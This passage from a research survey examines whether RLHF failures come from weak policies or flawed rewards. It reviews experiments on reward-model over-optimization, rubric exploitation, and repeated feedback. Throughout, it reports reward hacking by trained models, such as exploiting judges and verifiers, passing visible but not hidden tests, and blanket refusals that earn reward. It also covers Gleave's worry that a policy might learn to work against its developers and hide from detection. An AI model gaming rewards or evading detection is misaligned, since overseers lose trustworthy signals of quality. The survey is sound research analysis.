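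The cheapest way to judge a reward is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it agrees with people or with the reference. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model then served in turn as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

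( Q(π̂) − Q(π₀) ) / ( Q(π\*) − Q(π₀) )

Here Q is the reference's average score, π₀ is the starting policy, π̂ is a policy optimized against the proxy, and π\* is one optimized against the reference with the same settings. Any constant or scale factor in the reference cancels.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 with best-of-n selection and 0.61 with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. These correlations are stronger than "weak" suggests, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. As selection became stricter, quality hardly fell with one reference but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

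If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of each gain in proxy reward was a real gain in quality. Half of the gain would be real at 75% accuracy, but only about a tenth at 60%. Lambert and Calandra give 60% to 75% as the usual maximum for agreement with human choices, so differences within that range could matter a great deal. But some of the pairs that Wen and colleagues tested did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the reward models' errors depended on the responses.

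Evaluating the final policy also cannot show whether a failure came from learning the reward or from optimizing the policy, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If the starting policy had a quality of 4, the bad-reward case and the weak-policy case would both achieve a third of the possible gain.

Later work still finds that a reward model's benchmark score does not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, reports four whose scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, yet the policies that PPO trained with them scored within a point of one another. Other reward models, which were built from a different model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged in PPO. Razin and colleagues had warned that benchmark accuracy may mislead because RLHF uses the reward model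 to score only the training prompts and the current policy's own responses. But when Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from the model they were optimizing, it predicted PPO results slightly better and best-of-n results worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) still describes the mismatch between accuracy and policy quality as a recurring challenge, although it reports that its own scores track policy quality more closely than those of other benchmarks.

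Lambert calls it "an open research question" which types of training error cause the common failures of chat models. In the three-term split, a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences or that overfits its data would show up as undervaluation or overvaluation, and imperfect optimization of the policy would show up as a shortfall. Lambert also asks how well the judgments of paid contractors represent what users want. If an experiment defines quality by the contractors' judgments, none of the three terms will capture the difference between those judgments and what users want.

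## Experiments that vary the policy and the reward model separately

Since 2022, researchers have tested language models by enlarging the policy while keeping the reward fixed, or by improving the reward while keeping the policy fixed. Larger policies have mostly given better answers, as Christiano expected, but have often exploited a faulty reward about as much as smaller ones did.

### The first fitted curves

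By 2022 researchers had often seen over-optimization but had rarely measured it, because human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference in place of human raters. It picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept a tenth of these choices for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or PPO, and recorded how the reference reward changed during optimization.

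The reference reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose reference reward counts as zero. For best-of-n, the reference reward closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to each set of runs. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β times that distance.

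Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, partly because its slope is infinite at the start, so it cannot be exactly right there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits policies trained with DPO when GPT-4's preferences measure quality, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in quality are better established than the exact shape of the curve.

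Errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality could not have caused the fall in the reference score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy rated "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a reference score of 0.48. Out of 100, it rated a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a reference score of −0.34.

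The best of 30,000 responses described a pothole, and the reference model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. So the reference model can score answers wrongly even on an easy riddle. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of such errors, but it would not remove a bias that the reference model has on every prompt.

### Larger reward models

In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reference reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats of KL divergence. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 1.79 at about 20 nats. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimization before quality falls, and gives a better policy at the peak. More comparisons also helped, as the next section explains. A KL penalty only made training stop sooner along the same curve, though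 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Both sides can claim this effect, because a reward model that is too small is at once a weak model and a bad reward.

In later experiments, larger reward models helped on tasks with right answers, but results on other tasks were mixed. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. Before RLHF, the policy averaged 50.7% on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Training with four responses per prompt raised the average to 52.3% with the smaller reward model and 53.5% with the larger one. But on a Chinese test of open-ended answers, the policy trained with the smaller reward model clearly did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in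 the preference data.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) kept a 7-billion-parameter policy fixed and varied the reward model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest reward model raised scores on a chat benchmark mainly by making responses longer. With the largest, response length stayed much more stable, chat scores were the best after correcting for style, and accuracy on competition mathematics was about 3% higher. The choice of reward model changed programming results by less than 1%.

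Larger reward models are not always harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs in which one response was good and the other had features meant to win undeserved reward. The models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most kinds of pair than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters. The models came from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if one developer enlarged its own model.

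### The policy-size result in Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, both trained against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher reference reward and gained less before its peak. Its reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had thought that a larger policy might over-optimize much sooner. The gap between proxy and reference rewards was also almost the same for both policies. Results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

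At a given KL divergence, the larger policy performed better but exploited the proxy to the same extent. This goes against the expectation that stronger policies exploit a fixed reward more, but it doesn't support the hope that they exploit it less. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger policy may have been better only at modeling the human demonstrations it started from.

The result is too limited to support the common summary that policy size doesn't matter. The experiment compared only two sizes, one five times the other, and the researchers described the comparison as brief. The larger policy also moved less far in KL divergence over the same number of steps, so comparing the policies at equal KL divergence is different from comparing them after equal training. And the reference model was no bigger than the larger policy, so its scores may not have reflected some of that policy's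 advantages or exploits.

Hou and colleagues tested a much wider range of policy sizes, from 9 billion to about 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest, which they describe as inverse scaling. This does not show that the largest policy was exploiting the reward, because a larger policy already answers more questions correctly before RLHF and has less room to improve. Gao and colleagues explain their own result the same way.

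During Hou and colleagues' training runs, the proxy reward kept rising long after most test scores had leveled off. Errors in the reward could explain this, but so could a policy that has reached the limit of what it can solve. Both explanations are equally possible because a reward model can score one wrong solution higher than another.

### When larger agents did worse

The strongest evidence that capability makes a bad reward more harmful comes from outside language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

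As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, which earned a higher reward. As a hypothetical example, if 20 highway cars travel at 30 meters per second and slow to 28 when a car merges, the average speed of all 21 cars is 28. If the merging car stays stopped on the ramp, the average is 28.6, but that car never completes its commute.

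Four flawed rewards did no harm. In one version of Riverraid, for example, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points. Whether a flawed reward causes harm therefore depends on which strategies earn it. The true reward sometimes fell even when it was positively correlated with the proxy, but the most highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking.

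The count of five also depends on how one defines the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a patient who cannot afford the insulin, though one who can afford it would call it an improvement.

Larger agents did worse here, but the larger policy of Gao and colleagues did better. This is partly because Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so a small one might never find the strategy of blocking the ramp. A language model already has most of its abilities when RLHF begins, and a larger one starts with better answers. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues compared them after training, however far each had moved. A larger policy could exploit the reward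 no more than a smaller one at the same KL divergence and still end up worse because training moves it farther.

### Two kinds of judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied both the policy and the reward model on short-story writing, a task without right answers. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on its choices for other pairs. Policies of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories per prompt, a judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy on the picks for about 460 steps.

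Answer-Only judges name the better story immediately, while Thinking judges write out their reasoning first. The researchers trained Answer-Only judges directly on the correct choices and Thinking judges by reinforcement learning, so any difference could come from the training method as well as the reasoning.

With a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, each larger policy reached a higher reference rating. With a Thinking judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest rating, but it peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of training.

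The ratings are Elo ratings, so a policy that leads by D points is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons. In a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy and Thinking judge, the judge's rating of its own policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference rating fell from 803 to 501. By the reference rating, the policy at step 320 would win about 85% of comparisons with the policy at step 460.

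Larger policies peaked earlier, as the reward explanation predicts if capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Raychev and colleagues mention this possibility but don't claim to have shown it. The larger policies may instead have moved farther with each step, especially as the standard recipe used one learning rate for every size. If so, they could have peaked at the same KL divergence as the smaller ones, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The surviving records of KL divergence are not reliable enough to check this.

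Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the 16 runs in which they had matched the two kinds of judge. The table shows the rating gain associated with each doubling in size and, in brackets, the share of comparisons that such a lead would win.

| Kind of judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-Only | 176 points (73%) | 136 points (69%) |
| Thinking | 119 points (66%) | 116 points (66%) |

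Policy size and judge size thus had effects of similar magnitude. Larger judges helped even when they were bigger than the policy, and a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with the 14-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge. But the formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs. It also uses the average of each run's five best checkpoints, so the early decline of the 8-billion-parameter policy hardly affects it. A developer who trained every policy to the end would see a smaller benefit from size under Thinking judges.

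The more accurate judge usually trained the worse policy. At every size, Thinking judges agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet Answer-Only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 points at the peak. The exception was the setting with the smallest policy. Even among Thinking judges, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Wen and colleagues had found a weak link between accuracy and policy quality, and these results extend that finding to judges that write out their reasoning.

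These results depend on a reference that is itself a learned Answer-Only model, so it may share biases with the Answer-Only judges. At the peak of one Answer-Only run, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Few readers would consider that good writing, so it suggests that the policy had learned to exploit a bias shared by its judge and the reference.

Raychev and colleagues therefore had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the Answer-Only stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The reference ratings imply that the Answer-Only stories should have won about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other, but they won 17 of 40 (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). The second judge's choices therefore show a much smaller advantage than the reference ratings do, if any.

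### Rubrics with weak and strong verifiers

A rubric splits the reward into separate criteria, so researchers can see which ones a policy has exploited. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions. A verifier model decided which criteria each response met. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

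Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the verifier had just started to credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Criteria that the policy met earlier don't count, so the rate reflects what the policy is currently learning. The researchers regard the rate as a lower bound because a credit counts as rejected only if every panel member rejects it.

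With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak verifier's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

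The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They often gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion for the summer question might require the response to mention both the tilt of the Earth's axis and the longer days, and a verifier might give credit for the tilt alone. They also often credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a response that was merely on the right topic.

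Mahmoud and colleagues then repeated the medical experiment using the weak verifier and policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. All three sizes began with an exploitation rate near 39% and finished about 25 percentage points higher. Larger policies were better overall, earning more reward throughout from the panel, the comparison's main measure of quality. But a similar and growing share of what each policy learned was false credits.

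Policies with equal rates can differ in how much they exploit the verifier, because the rate can rise either when false credits multiply or when the policy is running out of criteria it can really meet. The three policies ended with similar scores from the weak verifier but different scores from the panel, and the gap between the two scores was smaller for larger policies, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiment the gap hardly changed with size. The 32-billion-parameter policy had its best panel score at its last checkpoint, so exploitation had not yet outweighed real improvement, while the 7-billion-parameter policy peaked about halfway through training.

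### What a strong verifier could not fix

Although the strong verifier applied the rubrics well, the medical policy trained with it was arguably worse than the starting policy. The panel of three models favored the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but favored the starting policy on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

Training had made responses 2.8 times as long. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A rubric like this for the summer question might give full marks to a response that explains the tilt of the axis and then wrongly adds that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

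Better verification still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. The remaining decline came from what the rubric left out, because a verifier can check only the criteria in the rubric.

Some of the decline may reflect the instructions for judging without a rubric. The panel had to score conciseness separately and count false claims, and longer answers were likely to do worse on both. The trained policy's higher score on HealthBench appears to contradict the result. But HealthBench is itself a rubric, with about three quarters of its weight on things that should be present, so it probably misses some of the same problems.

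Mahmoud and colleagues had no human ratings of the trained policies' responses, but they checked the panel against medical and science experts on other responses. It agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. They ran each configuration once. They varied policy size only with the weak verifier, so their results don't show whether a larger policy would exploit an incomplete rubric more or less.

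### Changing the policy and the reward together

Most of these experiments change one part at a time. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined four policy sizes with several rewards. The policies answered questions about images and were supposed to refuse only the risky ones. An outcome-only reward checked the form of the response, which let policies gain reward by refusing. An answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged the responses and compared their quality, on a ten-point scale, with that of responses from the same policy before reinforcement learning.

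| Policy size | Reward | Responses judged to be reward hacking | Average change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Outcome-only | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 2 billion | Answer-aware | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 32 billion | Outcome-only | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| 32 billion | Answer-aware | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Enlarging the policy reduced reward hacking more than improving the reward did. Most of that reduction came by 8 billion parameters, where the hacking rate had fallen to 19.1%. But only the better reward made training beneficial on average. After training with the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter policy gave a worse response than before on 54.9% of the samples, compared with 26.4% with the answer-aware reward.

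Making a reward more detailed can increase hacking. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for evidence from the image, hacking by the smallest policy rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, because the check was easy to satisfy without using the image. The effect of policy size depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that rewarded the policy for one exact refusal phrase, going from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters cut hacking from 67.2% to 45.5% with one algorithm but left it at about two thirds with another.

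These experiments suggest only that a larger policy can improve quality without eliminating reward exploitation. Average quality improved with model size in most of the language-model experiments, as expected by those who predicted that failures would shrink as models grew, but failures persisted under a fixed bad reward in nearly all of them, as the other side predicted. Neither side predicted how much the size of the effect would vary between experiments.

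In some settings, larger policies exploit the reward more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports hacking rates of 8%, 48% and 65% in one environment for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Substantial hacking appeared only in models that also showed, when probed directly, that they understood how to exploit the evaluator. These results may differ from Yao and colleagues' because the exploits differ in difficulty. Even a small model can refuse every question, and a larger one has better ways to earn reward. Fooling an evaluator whose weaknesses are hidden takes skill, as did blocking the highway ramp, so small models fail at it. If this is right, enlarging a policy will replace crude exploits with sophisticated ones.

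### What remains untested at frontier scale

Comparing finished models cannot show whether failures come from weak models or bad reward signals. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long tasks with visible tests and checked their programs with hidden ones. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, but even the strongest models' scores dropped somewhat. A weak model may fail hidden tests because it cannot build the whole program, even if it did not try to exploit the visible tests. The models also differ in far more than size.

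For these reasons, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons. It cites a more controlled comparison between two models from the same family that differ in their training. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

The controlled experiments on language models stop well short of today's frontier in at least one respect each.

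| Experiment | Largest policy | Source of the training reward | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion | Learned reward model | 6-billion-parameter reward model |
| Hou and colleagues | About 200 billion | Learned reward model | Mostly tests with right answers |
| Raychev and colleagues | 8 billion | Learned judge | 32-billion-parameter judge |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 32 billion | Rubric and verifier | Panel of three frontier models |
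| Yao and colleagues | 32 billion | Written rules | 235-billion-parameter judge |

None of these experiments used careful human ratings as the main measure of quality. Hou and colleagues worked at the largest scale, but they used a test with right answers, which can hardly detect flattery. In the other experiments, a policy that learned to please the judging model in ways people dislike would appear to have improved. A decisive experiment would train policies of several sizes, up to frontier scale, against one reward model fitted to human choices. It would compare them at equal KL divergence as well as after equal training, repeat each run, and have well-informed people rate the responses.

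Frontier developers can also replace the reward model during training, but these experiments did not test that. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·log k to the final reference reward. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, an assumption they leave for others to check.

They also cautioned against extending their curves to much stronger models. Their policies found the proxy reward model's errors by chance during training and were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. A policy that could do so might exploit a reward model at a KL divergence where the curves still predict improvement.

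## How far more feedback repairs the reward

A reward model may score the wrong response higher because it has seen too few comparisons. If that were the only cause of such errors, the two explanations would largely agree, because the reward would be bad, as Conjecture and Karpathy say, and more feedback would fix it, as Hilton says. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons were harder to over-optimize, but they could not describe the effect of dataset size as neatly as that of model size.

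### A ceiling on the gain from comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much true reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. Their model has a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Raters compare M pairs, which the developer chooses without knowing how good the responses are. The policy may then use the results to move up to K nats of KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in true reward is at most

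σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in braces.

K limits the gain by limiting optimization pressure. Shifting a normal distribution upward by Δ without changing its shape takes Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats allow a gain of σ√(2K). The proof shows that no policy can gain more with K nats, even one chosen with exact knowledge of every reward.

The limit set by M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about the other responses, so their expected quality is average. At best, the policy picks the top response among those 2pM, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for picking an average response when none of the compared ones is better.

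Suppose p = 0.01 and K is large. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is about 3.90σ. A million comparisons raise it by 14%, to 4.45σ. The hundredfold increase Hilton speculated about would raise the bound by a third if it started from WebGPT's 20,000 comparisons. Doubling the 3.90σ bound would take about 800 trillion comparisons. With a budget of K = 4, however, the bound reaches 2.83σ at about 2,700 comparisons, and more data does not raise it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), or by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

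Real gains can be much lower than the bound. To show that a policy can match the bound's slow growth, Aouad and colleagues analyze a design in which raters compare every pair within a set of √(2M) responses, where M is the number of comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, the set has 447 responses, of which four or five are relevant to a typical prompt. Even if raters never make a mistake, the best of those is only about 1σ above average. A million comparisons raise this to about 1.7σ. In this design, ten times the data increases the gain by far more than the 14% rise in the bound, but the gain is still well below the bound.

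In this model, raters make random mistakes, mostly on pairs that are close in quality, but have no systematic bias. The model therefore doesn't cover a case where 60% of raters prefer the well-written wrong explanation of summer. The ceiling would still hold under such a bias, because it already allows for perfect knowledge of every compared response, but more data would no longer be certain to bring the policy closer to the best response.

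### The fit to a simulated rater

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which were paired to give 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest reference reward reached at any amount of selection.

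For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b·√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and a curve based on log M explained 99.0%. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. The first two fit almost equally well because they have nearly the same shape over this range once each is shifted and scaled to fit the data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula, though √(log M) did fit better than log M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

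Random labeling mistakes did not change the pattern. When the researchers altered a third of the labels, the predicted curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. They did not use human raters or train a policy, and they added data only by adding prompts. They also chose every pair in advance, so neither the theory nor the experiment covers raters who judge a policy's outputs after it has learned from earlier ratings.

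### Gleave and Greenblatt on correcting exploits

In 2023, AI safety researchers Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about how much this kind of repeated feedback can fix. Gleave, of the research organization FAR.AI, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a policy will exploit any reward model that certain inputs can fool, because training rewards it for finding those inputs.

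Much of Gleave's evidence came from the board game Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program won 94 of 100 games, although training it took only 8% of the computing power used to train the version of KataGo it played. In one strategy, the program gets KataGo to build a circular group of stones and then captures the group. Human amateurs can learn to do the same. If exploiting a superhuman program takes so much less computing power than training one, a policy should be able to exploit a reward model easily.

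Greenblatt replied in the comments that ordinary RLHF does not need such a robust reward model, as long as developers keep collecting human feedback. When a policy finds an exploit, raters see the resulting responses in their comparisons and mark them down, and the next reward model learns to give them low scores. The policy may then find another exploit, which raters correct in the same way. The reward model therefore only has to be right about what the current policy tends to write. On this view, poor robustness is a problem of sample efficiency, because it means that a developer needs more labels. Greenblatt thought sample efficiency was already adequate and would improve as models grew.

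The earlier example of a reward model that overrates apologies shows why this could work. Before training, apologies without an answer make up 0.1% of responses, so only about 2 in 1,000 comparisons pair an apology with a real answer. After training with β = 0.5, they make up 96% of responses, and about 77 in 1,000 comparisons pair the two. Because the policy exploits the error, raters get almost 40 times as many chances to correct it.

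Gleave accepted that enough rounds of feedback would probably produce an accurate reward model, but thought the number of labels could be enormous. Suppose any combination of 20 superficial features can fool a reward model. Raters would need only 20 corrections if correcting each feature once were enough, but about a million if they had to correct every combination separately. Gleave also expected developers to need much more training, and so more labels, once they wanted models to outperform people instead of drawing on skills learned in pretraining.

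Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about how dangerous exploits of the reward model would be. Greenblatt expected them to make a policy less useful but not harmful, and thought companies would fix them early for commercial reasons. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior even temporarily might train part of the policy to work against its developers, and that later corrections might only train that part to avoid detection.

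Greenblatt pointed out that DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that DPO only made the problem implicit. The later finding that quality also rises and then falls under DPO supports Gleave's suspicion.

In a later exchange under the post about Go, Gleave mostly agreed with Greenblatt about standard RLHF with repeated human feedback. At worst, Gleave wrote, the policy would keep moving from one exploit to another, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". With enough human data and some tuning, the method would probably work. But Gleave thought that some tasks might need far more feedback than others, and that companies would then train on cheaper, less reliable rewards.

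The agreement was also conditional on people being able to recognize the exploit. Raters cannot supply the correction once responses become too complex for them to judge. Even on a simple question like the summer one, raters may miss the exploit if most of them share the misconception.

### Four rounds of feedback

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this kind of repeated correction in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reference model picked the better responses. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and optimized the policy against it.

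Greenblatt's prediction was fairly accurate. The gap between proxy and reference rewards narrowed with each round. After one round, the reference reward turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive when the policy restarted from its original state each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried.

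More data explained only part of the improvement. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but results also improved substantially when the researchers trained each one on only the latest comparisons, so that the fourth had no more data than the first. The new comparisons helped because they covered responses that the policy had learned to write.

Correcting the reward model did not always repair the policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average reference reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When each round restarted from the original policy, with comparisons combined in the same way, results improved every time. Wolf and colleagues blame the policy's loss of variety during long training, which leaves fewer different responses to reinforce. Gleave had similarly suggested returning the policy to an earlier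 checkpoint whenever raters correct the reward model. This undoes the damage but also discards whatever the policy has learned since then.

The experiment met Gleave's condition by design, because the reference model both supplied the labels and defined quality. The models were also small, and a stronger policy might find exploits that four rounds would not correct.

Go programs provide a harder test. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes three defenses for them. These worked against known attacks, but the researchers then found new kinds of attack that defeated them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues) identifies one of the defenses as iterated adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly find attacks and train the program to resist them. This supports Gleave's doubt that correction ever produces a fully robust model. It is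 weaker evidence against Greenblatt, who didn't expect full robustness. In Go, the attacker can keep searching for weaknesses in a finished program, whereas in RLHF the developer can limit how long a policy trains before raters check it again.

### Labels collected during training

Developers can also update the policy and the reward model after every small batch of labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and using a larger reward model to simulate the raters. For each prompt, their algorithm sampled several responses and used its uncertainty about the reward to choose two for the simulated rater to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well as one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance.

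Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels collected this way would match a billion collected in advance. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation, since their experiments used at most 200,000 prompts. It also sounds larger than the improvement in quality would be, because when quality grows as slowly as in the bound of Aouad and colleagues, even a modest improvement takes an enormous amount of extra data. With p = 0.01 and ample K, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises that bound by only 30%.

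The performance of earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, despite frequent new labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal. This changed how the policy learned, not what the raters chose, so a lack of feedback was probably not the main cause.

### Larger and cleaner datasets

If exploits come from a shortage of data, reward models trained on many more comparisons should be harder to fool. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They treated the answer with more net votes as the better one, then tested how well the models predicted which response was better in 12 other datasets.

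More data steadily improved models of every size at spotting planted factual errors and well-written answers that were off topic or incomplete. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may overrate such answers because of insufficient training data. This is good evidence for merging the two explanations, because a policy can exploit these kinds of error.

When trained on more data, larger models improved on more of the tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, while smaller models improved little or not at all. A reward model therefore also needs enough capacity to learn from the comparisons.

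More data did not clearly improve scores on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. As training continued, their models became more neutral about features such as length, while some of the people and AI judges behind the tests favored longer or richer responses. A model that ignores length will score worse on such a test even if it has become better at judging quality, and collecting more votes cannot show whether the model's standard or the test's is right.

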